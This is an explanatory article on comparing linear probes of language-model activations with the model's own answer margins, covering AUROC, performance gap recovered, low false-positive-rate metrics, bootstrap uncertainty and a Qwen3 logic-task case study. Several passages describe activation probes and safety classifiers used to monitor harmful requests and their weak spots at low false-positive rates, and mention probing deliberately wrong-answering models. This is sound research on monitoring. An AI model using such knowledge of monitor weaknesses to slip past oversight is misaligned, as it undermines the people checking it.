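# How well linear probes recover a model's own performance on a task

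## What a linear probe is and what it is compared with

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the internal activations of a neural network without changing the network. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer while it processes an input. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a single score, which might represent how likely a statement is to be true or how positive a film review is. Researchers use probes to find out what information is available at different points inside a network. Engineers also use them to monitor running models with little extra compute.

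It is natural to compare a probe with the full model, which does the same task through its normal output. For example, if a language model answers nine out of ten yes/no questions correctly, researchers can test how close a probe, a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, comes to that accuracy. Sometimes the probe does better than the model. How surprising that is depends on what the researchers trained the probe to predict and which of the model's outputs they compared it with, and published comparisons differ on both.

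*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "probe" for classifiers attached to image-recognition networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that each represent a single word. Most recent work is on language models.

### From prompt to answer

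A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It begins by looking up a vector for each token in the prompt. Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one running vector for every token position. A layer doesn't replace the running vector. It computes two updates, one in its attention part and one in its feed-forward part, and adds them on. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for a single position, which in words is:

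new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The activation used to probe a language model is usually the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

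Attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the vector of the current one, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. The vector at the last position of a prompt can therefore hold information about everything that came before, so many probes use it as their input.

The model's next word also comes from the last position. After the final layer, the model normalises the vector there, which in the common version (LayerNorm) means subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and applying a learned scale and offset. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score, called a logit, for each token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only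 on the differences between logits. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

### The probe

A probe for a yes/no question takes an activation h and computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. Many researchers then squash the score into the range from 0 to 1 with a logistic function, which doesn't change the order of the examples. The weight vector w is the probe's direction. In geometric terms, the probe projects every activation onto a line running along w and keeps only the place where it lands. Two activations that differ only at right angles to w get the same score, however far apart they are. With more than two classes the probe has one direction per class, and Alain and Bengio's original formula, softmax(Wh + b),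 is of this type.

To fit w and b, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations and finds the values that best predict the labels from them, usually by logistic regression. The model's own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and a probe should likewise measure the model without changing it. If the training signal flowed back into the model, its activations would shift to suit the probe, and the probe's score would no longer describe the original model. Freezing also saves time because the saved activations can be reused. With one image classifier, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 training images a second through the network, but could read saved activations for 6,000 a second from disk.

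Researchers use linear probes partly for mathematical reasons, even though a small neural network would often score higher. Fitting a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The last step of the model being probed is also linear, so a linear probe tests whether an earlier layer already holds the answer in a form that a linear step could use.

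The main reason, though, is that a powerful classifier might do the task by itself. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could read them in time to run away. A big enough classifier could learn to find the lion in the bytes, and its success would tell us nothing about the network's layers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of error detection, makes the same choice deliberately, on the grounds that a linear probe succeeds only if the two classes are linearly separable in the activations. (In practice the separation is a matter of degree.)

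Belinkov reports a contrary argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a layer holds. The argument is right about information, but it doesn't help much here because no layer can hold more information about the answer than the prompt does. A sufficiently complex probe could therefore in principle do just as well on the raw text.

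Simplicity doesn't remove the problem altogether. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that even a sufficiently rich random transformation of the input allows an accurate linear readout. A probe is also a separate classifier from the model, so its success shows that the information is decodable, but not that the model uses it.

### One question followed both ways

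In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They told the model to answer with exactly one word, YES or NO. In half of the 1,200 trials the conclusion was valid, and in the other half it differed from a valid one by a single edit. Most of the edits changed a statement to its opposite, but a few swapped the roles of two terms, so that "the module" and "the application" changed places.

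The model turns each of these prompts into tokens, and its layers update the vector at each position. At layer 18, the researchers copied out the vector h at one position and computed w·h + b, where a high score means "valid". They tried both the last token of the prompt and the answer token, and their main result comes from the answer token. They fitted w and b on other prompts and tested each probe only on a logical structure absent from its training data.

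Meanwhile the model carries on as if nothing had happened. The remaining layers add their updates at the last position of the prompt, the model normalises the final vector, and the unembedding matrix produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, including YES and NO. The difference between those two logits is the answer margin:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = u·h_final

Here h_final is the normalised final vector and u is the unembedding vector for YES minus the one for NO. If the model can choose only between these two tokens, it answers YES when the margin m is above zero and NO when it is below. Its probability of YES is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so sorting the trials by margin or by probability gives the same order. A model writing freely may not follow this rule. When Villuri and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 without the restriction, 113 of its 1,200 responses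 contained neither word.

The small model answered YES to all 1,200 prompts, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The probe classified 89.8% of the same prompts correctly. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, was 0.964. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it always stayed far enough above zero that the model answered YES.

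### Three questions that are easy to confuse

What a probe's score means depends on the label the probe is trained to predict. Suppose a model is given "327+471=" and answers 698, when the right answer is 798. A probe could be trained to predict the leading digit of the true sum (7), which tests whether the probe can do the task. It could instead be trained to predict the leading digit of the model's answer (6), which tests whether it can predict what the model will say, or whether the model got that digit right (no), which tests whether it can predict the model's correctness.

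In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used probes to answer all three questions from the same activations. They gave additions of this kind to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and took the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. They chose 800 sums so that the model got the leading digit right in half of them. In the deepest layers, their probes predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy and the true digit with over 90%. Because the model was wrong on half the sums, a probe that had merely learned to copy its digit would have been wrong about the true digit half the time.

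In this experiment, the probe that Sun and colleagues call "linear" predicted the digit as a number on a scale, and it did badly. Logistic regression, which is also linear in the sense used here but has a separate direction for each digit, did well. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model arranges digits in something like a circle, which would explain why one line can't put them in order. Their detectors of wrong answers mostly exceeded 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but none of them was a single direction. The logistic version, for example, predicted the model's digit and the true digit separately and flagged the answer as wrong when the two differed.

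Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes had just learned to add. At layer 5, small neural networks could already recover the digits of the two input numbers with 88–100% accuracy, so a probe that did its own addition should have succeeded there too. But the true sum became readable only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes sharpen partial, noisy information about the result than that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

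Other studies address only one of the three questions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trains probes to predict the model's final answer from activations taken before it writes any reasoning. For Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC was 0.997 on questions about anachronisms but only 0.688 on logical deduction, where the model probably works out its answer while writing. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also trains probes on the model's own verdict, here on which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. A probe could score highly in either study even if the model were usually wrong.

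A correctness probe is trained to predict whether the model's own answer is right. It can rely on shortcuts, because right and wrong answers can differ in length or style. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) deals with this by attaching the word "True" or "False" to each generated answer and training the probe to predict whether the attached word fits. The answer's length then doesn't help the probe, because correct and incorrect answers both appear with both words.

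The questions become indistinguishable when the model's behaviour is too regular. If a model answers every training example correctly, the true answer and the model's answer are the same label, so fitting a probe cannot show which one it has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) raises this problem for probes meant to detect truth, and recommends including examples where the model answers deceptively, if labelled ones exist. Qwen3-0.6B, by contrast, always said YES. It was therefore right exactly when the conclusion was valid, so the probe for validity was also a correctness probe. A probe for what the model would say could not be trained, because there was only one answer to predict.

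### What the probe's score is set against

The simplest baseline is the emitted answer, the word the model produces. Users see this answer, so it is the right comparison for testing whether a probe would be more useful to them than the model's reply. But the answer is only a yes or a no, while the probe gives a graded score, and much of the information in the model's margin between yes and no is lost when it is reduced to a word. Compared with the emitted answers in the logic task, the probe's 89.8% accuracy appears to show that it found information the model's answers did not reveal.

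The probe's advantage over the answer margin looks much smaller, at 0.964 to 0.887. This comparison is fairer because both are graded scores, and it isolates what the probe finds beyond the information that has already reached the output. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses a measure closely related to the margin, the model's probability of answering YES. On the half of the items where a model is most confident, it subtracts the AUROC of that confidence from the AUROC of the probe. A positive result means that the probe detects something beyond the model's confidence.

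The remaining comparison is with a model prompted or trained to do the same classification, which comes up most often in monitoring. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) wanted to detect properties such as violence in text passages. A plain probe can use the activations a model produces while reading "Bob punches Joe", without a prompt that mentions violence. To use the model itself as the classifier, they had to append a question asking whether the passage contained violence, run the model again, and take the Yes logit minus the No logit. This difference is also an answer margin, but it comes from a different prompt and takes extra computation. They also fitted probes to the activations from the longer prompt, so those probes and the margin come from the same run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*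 (2026) likewise compares probes with classifiers built from language models, and its basic linear probe averages w·h over all the tokens in a text.

None of these alternatives learns from labelled examples as the probe does, and a model prompted with only the question sees no examples at all. Tillman and Mossing found that the prompted model was a strong baseline and that probes could beat it given enough training data. A fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on the same labels, so that its own weights can change. Belinkov's review describes such dedicated models as a "skyline", an upper limit to measure a probe against. Tillman and Mossing didn't run that comparison, though they mention anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks.

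## Measures for comparing a probe with the full model

Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. It is easy to understand, but it depends on where the classifier draws the line between yes and no, which makes it a poor way to compare a probe with a model. For example, a model might judge four true statements and four false ones with these answer margins:

- true statements: 5.0, 4.2, 3.9, 3.1
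- false statements: 3.5, 2.8, 2.4, 2.0

All eight margins are above zero, so the model outputs yes every time and its accuracy is 50%. But the true statements mostly have higher margins than the false ones, so moving the threshold from 0 to 3.0 makes seven of the eight answers correct. The only error is the false statement with a margin of 3.5.

Qwen3-0.6B behaved like this in the logic task. A probe is much less likely to, because fitting it to labelled examples sets b as well as w, and b determines the threshold. The model's zero point is a by-product of its general training, and nobody adjusted it for the task. So when a probe is more accurate than a model, the whole advantage may come from the fitted value of b.

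Accuracy also depends on the share of cases in each class. If nine out of ten statements were true, a model that labeled every statement true would score 90%.

One solution is to fit a threshold for the model too, using the probe's labelled training examples, and then compare accuracies on new cases. Picking 3.0 after looking at the eight margins, as above, slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Most researchers instead use a measure that needs no threshold.

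### The ROC curve and AUROC

At any threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that do. Here the positive cases are the true statements. Lowering the threshold raises both rates:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 25% | 0% | 62.5% |
| 3.7 | 75% | 0% | 87.5% |
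| 3.0 | 100% | 25% | 87.5% |
| 2.2 | 100% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The model's own threshold of zero gives the point in the top right corner, where everything counts as a yes. AUROC is the area under the curve. In this example the curve has a height of 0.75 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ 0.94.

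In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained why this area equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The four true and four false statements form 16 such pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with the true statement at 3.1 and the false one at 3.5, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94 again.

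AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves this order leaves it unchanged, as Mallen, Brumley and colleagues note in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). If we subtract 3 from all the margins, double them or turn them into probabilities, the AUROC is still 15/16. The probe's b has no effect on AUROC either.

A probe's AUROC should therefore be compared with the AUROC of the model's margin, not with the model's accuracy. A probe that ranked the eight statements exactly as the margin does would have an AUROC of 0.94, while the model's accuracy would be 0.50. That gap would look like hidden knowledge, even though the probe's ranking contains no information that the margin's lacks.

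Calculating an AUROC from the model's yes/no answers doesn't solve the problem. Any two cases with the same answer are then tied, and the formula reduces to

AUROC of the answers = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, this is just the accuracy. For the model that always says yes, it is 0.5.

AUROC also has a drawback: it measures how well a score could separate the cases, not how well the answers actually given separate them. Someone who reads only the always-yes model's answers gets no benefit from its AUROC of 0.94. Hanley and McNeil make a similar point about medical tests: the area under the curve doesn't account for the real proportions of sick and healthy patients or the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error. A complete comparison therefore also includes the model's accuracy.

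### Performance gap recovered

An AUROC of 0.90 might be close to everything the model can do on one task and far short of it on another. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, puts the probe on a scale between a floor and a ceiling:

PGR = (AUROC of probe − AUROC of floor) / (AUROC of ceiling − AUROC of floor)

The obvious way to compare a probe with the full model is to place the probe's AUROC on a scale from chance, 0.5, to the AUROC of the model's margin. If the probe scores 0.90 and the margin 0.98, the probe recovers 0.40/0.48, or 83%, of the gap between chance and the full model.

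That percentage depends heavily on the floor. If a classifier that only counts words in the prompt reaches 0.80, that is a fairer floor, and the same probe recovers 0.10/0.18, or 56%. Mallen and colleagues, who applied PGR to models fine-tuned to answer wrongly in certain contexts, took both the floor and the ceiling from other probes, so their percentages don't measure how much of a model's output performance a probe recovers.

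A probe can score above the "ceiling". In the logic task, Villuri and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.964 and the margin had 0.887, which would be a PGR of 120%.

The formula becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. One of Mallen and colleagues' datasets asks whether a city is the capital of a region, and its floor and ceiling were 0.89 and 0.93. With a gap of 0.04, every change of 0.01 in the probe's AUROC moves the PGR by 25 percentage points. Logistic regression had a PGR of −93% on this dataset, although its AUROC was only a few hundredths below the floor. On another dataset, about who wrote which books, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the PGRs of different methods ranged from −2,380% to 538%.

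Averaging such ratios gives misleading results, so Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs over datasets first and then calculated a single ratio. This gave 75% for their best method. A plain average of the method's 11 separate ratios would have been 27%, because the two datasets with tiny gaps lower it. When the gap is small, it is better to report the AUROCs themselves.

### Low false-positive rates

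Two ROC curves can have the same area under them and still cross, so one detector is better at low false-positive rates and the other at high ones. This matters for monitoring, where nearly all the traffic is harmless. With a million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms.

AUROC gives very little weight to performance at low false-positive rates. Rates from 0 to 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so performance there can change the area under the curve by at most 0.01. If 10 out of 1,000 harmless requests score higher than every harmful request and the other 990 score lower than all of them, the AUROC is 0.99. But an operator who can accept only five false alarms per 1,000 harmless requests will catch no harmful requests.

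Researchers often report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. For a false-positive rate of 1%, they set the threshold so that 1% of negative cases score above it, then calculate the share of positive cases that score above it.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared the two measures on 12 small language models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They came from four families, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version edited to stop it refusing requests. Each method of finding a harm direction used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for training. Its input was one vector per prompt, containing each coordinate's highest value across the prompt's tokens. The test set had 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, including 250 that look harmful.

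| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference between class means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle to a direction | 0.962 | 60.7% |

All three methods that learned from labels have a mean AUROC above 0.96, though the angle method fell to 0.902 on one model. The optimised direction and the difference of means differ by only 0.007 in mean AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate the optimised direction misses about 20% of the harmful prompts and the difference of means about 29%. This gap is probably real, because the optimised direction did at least as well on every model. However, the gap was more than 14 percentage points on six models and at most 2.5 points on the other six.

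The contrast between AUROC and true-positive rate was sharper when Llorente-Saguer applied the direction fitted on the base version of Gemma 3 to the instruction-tuned version. The AUROC was still fairly high at 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a direction fitted on the tuned model itself, but the true-positive rate dropped from 75% to 17.5%.

Full models can also have a high AUROC but a low true-positive rate when few false positives are allowed. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on these prompts but caught only 30% of the harmful ones at a 1% false-positive rate. Two other classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, did better than the probes on both measures, with true-positive rates of 93% and 99.6%.

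The result also depends on which harmless prompts are in the test. When these were ordinary instructions, ShieldGemma caught 80–95% of harmful prompts, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. When the harmless prompts looked harmful, it caught 15–31%. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore means little unless the researchers describe the harmless prompts they used.

This measure is noisy. One percent of 750 harmless prompts is seven or eight prompts, so the threshold depends on the scores of a few unusual prompts. For the edited version of Qwen2.5, the optimised direction had an AUROC of 0.981 (95% confidence interval 0.975 to 0.986), but its true-positive rate of 72% had a much wider interval, from 46% to 84%.

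Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study of detectors for requests about biological weapons, use a compromise called log-space AUROC. They plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate on a logarithmic axis, from 0.1% to 10%, and measure the area under that part of the curve. If the area is scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1, the formula is

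log-space AUROC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ TPR(f) df/f, for f from 0.001 to 0.1

where TPR(f) is the true-positive rate at false-positive rate f. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. Take a detector that catches 40% of harmful requests in the first stretch and 90% in the second. Its log-space AUROC is 0.65, while an ordinary average over the same range would be about 0.85, because the second stretch is ten times as wide.

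Using many thresholds makes the measure less noisy than a single true-positive rate. But it isn't on the same scale as ordinary AUROC, since a detector that guesses at random would score about 0.02 instead of 0.5. It also needs many negative cases, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% is one negative case in a thousand.

### Uncertainty

Any AUROC from a finite test set is an estimate. Hanley and McNeil give an approximate formula for its standard error, which needs only the AUROC itself (A), the number of positive cases (n₁) and the number of negative cases (n₀):

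SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the chance that two random positive cases both outscore the same negative case, and Q₂ the chance that one positive case outscores two random negative cases. The formula includes them because the pairs share cases. With 100 cases per class there are 10,000 pairs, but each case appears in 100 of them, so one odd case can distort many comparisons.

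An AUROC of 0.90 measured on 100 cases per class has a standard error of about 0.023 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.94. These cases form 10,000 positive-negative pairs, and if the pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.003. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

An error of 0.023 in the probe's AUROC changes the PGR by about 5 percentage points when the floor is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.98, but by 57 points when the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93. These figures don't include the effect of errors in the floor and ceiling.

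The formula is useful for judging published results that lack error bars. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* tested it on 40 drug discovery datasets and found that it agreed closely with a method that uses the full set of scores. But when the estimate is near 1, an interval that extends equally in both directions can go above 1, the highest possible value. This happens with the eight statements, where the formula gives a standard error of about 0.10.

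#### Comparing two scores on the same cases

A probe and a margin usually score the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Their errors then partly cancel out when a researcher subtracts one AUROC from the other. If r is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If the probe's score and the full model's score each have a standard error of 0.023, the standard error of their difference is 0.033 when the two estimates are uncorrelated and 0.015 when their correlation is 0.8. The difference can therefore be statistically significant even when the two confidence intervals overlap.

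A study needs far fewer cases when the two sets of scores are strongly correlated. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82. For continuous scores, it needs 2,807 cases per class at a correlation of 0.3 and 909 at a correlation of 0.8. Even 909 is far more than the 100 per class in the example above, so small studies can't settle whether a probe is slightly better than a margin.

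A paired bootstrap takes the correlation into account without a formula. The researcher draws cases at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each case keeps both its probe score and its margin, which makes the bootstrap paired. The researcher calculates the difference between the two AUROCs on the new sample and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If it excludes zero, chance in the selection of test cases is unlikely to explain the difference.

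The same procedure works for PGR if the researcher also recalculates the floor and ceiling for each sample. If the two are nearly equal in some samples, the interval becomes very wide, which correctly indicates that the ratio is unreliable.

#### Cases that belong together

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, but in language-model datasets they often aren't. Researchers may produce ten prompts from one template, ask several questions about one passage, or take activations from many tokens of one conversation. Medical studies can have the same problem. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley–McNeil formula may understate the uncertainty when a test set includes multiple lesions per patient.

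A clustered bootstrap draws whole groups instead of single cases. For example, all the prompts from a template enter the sample together, as do a valid conclusion and its edited, invalid copy.

When prompts share templates, the formula can greatly understate the standard error. In an extreme case, 100 prompts per class might come from ten templates, each reworded ten times without changing the scores. The test set then has only ten independent cases per class, and the standard error for an AUROC of 0.90 is about 0.074, more than three times the 0.023 that the formula gives for 100 independent cases.

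Both kinds of bootstrap normally keep the fitted probe fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from fitting it. Different training examples would have produced a somewhat different direction, and measuring this variation requires refitting the probe on different samples of the training data. Llorente-Saguer did so with five random subsets at each training-set size, and Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of their trained models over three orderings of the data.

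## The model's own answer as a linear direction in the last layer

When a language model chooses between two one-token answers, its last step is itself a linear classifier. If h is the final normalised activation, and u_yes and u_no are the rows of the unembedding matrix for YES and NO, the answer margin is

m = u_yes·h − u_no·h = (u_yes − u_no)·h

The model's "yes" logit minus its "no" logit has the form of a linear probe's score, w·h + b, with w = u_yes − u_no and b = 0. Some models add a constant to each logit, which gives a non-zero b. A probe learns its weights from labelled examples of the task, whereas the model's weights come from its general training. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes scoring with a fixed direction as a special case of linear probing.

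The best possible linear probe in the last layer uses whichever direction gives the highest AUROC. Since u_yes − u_no is one of the possible directions, this probe ranks the cases at least as well as the full model does.

Fitted probes can fall below this floor. If h has 1,024 coordinates and the training set has 300 examples, many directions separate the training examples perfectly, and most of them do worse on new cases. The test data may also differ from the training data in a way that hurts the probe more than the margin. Even with unlimited data, the probe can fall slightly short because logistic regression minimises a prediction loss and doesn't maximise AUROC directly. A shortfall doesn't mean that the activation lacks the information, since the margin is computed from the same vector. Scoring the test activations with u_yes − u_no as well as with the probe shows whether the probe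 has fallen below the floor, and takes little compute.

### Normalisation, longer answers and earlier layers

The argument is exact only for the activation after the final normalisation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) writes the logits of such a model in terms of the vector before normalisation. If that vector is r, with d coordinates and length |r|, the margin is

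m = √d × v·r / |r|

where v is u_yes − u_no with each coordinate multiplied by its learned weight. Dividing by the length can't change the sign of m, so a linear projection of r still determines which answer wins. But it can change the order of two prompts. If their projections v·r are 6 and 4 and their lengths are 3 and 1, their margins are in the ratio 2 to 4, and the order is reversed. A linear probe on r can't divide by the length, so it might rank slightly worse than the model even if the fit were perfect.

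Answers longer than one token are a more serious problem for the argument. The log-probability of "not valid" is the log-probability of "not" plus that of "valid" given "not", and the two terms come from activations at different positions. The softmax's normalising constant cancels when two log-probabilities from the same position are subtracted, but it doesn't cancel here. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) scores such labels by averaging the log-probability over their tokens. That average isn't a linear function of any single activation, so a linear probe isn't guaranteed to match it. Summing the probabilities of several spellings, such as "Yes" with and without a leading space, also makes the score slightly non-linear.

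The model's answer isn't guaranteed to be a linear direction in earlier layers, because the layers that follow are non-linear and may still be needed to compute it. Researchers can still apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an earlier activation, a method called the logit lens. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates a margin this way at every layer and trains a probe at each one for comparison. A poor margin at an early layer doesn't show that the information is missing, since the information may lie along a different direction there.

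### Wrong threshold, misaligned readout or missing information

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance. A toy example shows how they differ. Suppose the final activation has only two coordinates. The first is +1 if a conclusion is valid and −1 if it isn't, and the second is always 5. What the model answers then depends on u = u_yes − u_no:

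| u | Margin if valid | Margin if invalid | AUROC of margin | AUROC of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The model answers YES every time in all three rows. With u = (1, 1), only the threshold is wrong, and moving it from 0 to 5 corrects every answer. With u = (0, 1), the readout is misaligned. The activation contains the verdict, but the model's direction does not capture it, so no threshold helps. If the first coordinate were random, the information would be absent, and both the margin and the probe would have an AUROC of 0.5.

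The row with u = (−1, 1) is a reversed readout, in which the margin ranks the conclusions perfectly but in reverse order. Moving the threshold can't fix that either. Villuri and colleagues don't list this as a separate case, although it occurs in their data.

Real models show mixtures of these problems, and the diagnosis also depends on the probe's layer. If a probe at a middle layer succeeds but the margin fails, the unembedding rows may be misaligned, or the later layers may have lost the information before it reached the unembedding. A second probe on the final activation would help distinguish these two cases.

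### The logic task

Villuri and colleagues took 30 logical structures, each an argument of 8 to 16 steps, and wrote each one out in 20 subject areas. This gave 600 arguments, each with one valid and one invalid conclusion. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for all 30. They chose the layer using only the training structures, and for the smallest model it was layer 18 every time. The AUROC was at least 0.90 on every structure, so the probe had not simply memorised particular forms of argument.

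Qwen3-0.6B's habit of answering YES was robust. It continued when the researchers reversed the order of the options, and the model also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that they had generated with fixed rules. The larger versions of Qwen3 behaved very differently:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
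| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

For the smallest model, the probe's AUROC exceeds the margin's by 0.076 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096). By 8B, the difference is less than 0.01, and the interval barely excludes zero. A small difference can still be useful. A probe trained on other structures correctly classified 63% of the 4B model's 82 wrong answers.

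The 0.076 can't be attributed to misalignment alone, because the probe's input comes from layer 18 at the answer token, while the margin comes from the last layer one position earlier. Villuri and colleagues therefore also measured d′, the distance between the averages of the two classes divided by the spread within each class. In the 0.6B model, d′ was 1.72 along the model's own direction and 2.28 along the probe's. In the 4B model it was 3.74 along both, so the model's own direction separated the classes as well as the probe's did.

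### Repairing the answers with one number

The 0.6B model's margins were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each of the 30 in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, and the threshold hardly varied (2.93 ± 0.02). Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

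The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, about 40 points higher than that of the model's answers. The threshold accounts for 31 of those points, and the probe's better ranking accounts for the other 9. If the margins in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, a d′ of 1.72 limits accuracy to about 80.5%, so the repaired answers were already about as accurate as this margin allows.

Restricting the 8B model to the two answer tokens raises its score from 84.8% to 94.3% without calibration. Villuri and colleagues present the model's rise to 94.2% with calibration as another success for the method, but the problem was the 113 responses that contained neither answer word, not the threshold.

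Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. With four of them, the 0.6B model's average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to 81.9%. The examples reordered the trials somewhat (the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79), but the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions only slightly better, with AUROC rising from 0.880 to 0.893 on the trials used for this comparison. When the model could instead write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, which no threshold on the original margin could have achieved, probably because the extra text let it do more of the computation.

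Villuri and colleagues tested whether the threshold also explains why accuracy changes with prompt wording, using five models from three families and varying the phrasing, answer words and option order. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had their ordinary meanings, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (Spearman correlation −0.93). Accuracy was at chance when the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, even for models whose margins ranked the conclusions well. Fitting a threshold removed most of the variation in accuracy across prompts. For the 4B model, the standard deviation fell from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

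The threshold has to be refitted for each phrasing of the prompt. A threshold fitted for one phrasing gave 77–83% accuracy on another with a similar offset, but only 63–75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

It also failed when the labels were arbitrary symbols. In some prompts the model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%, whereas reversing the sign of the margin would have raised the AUROC to 0.97. The model had evidently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but swapped the two symbols.

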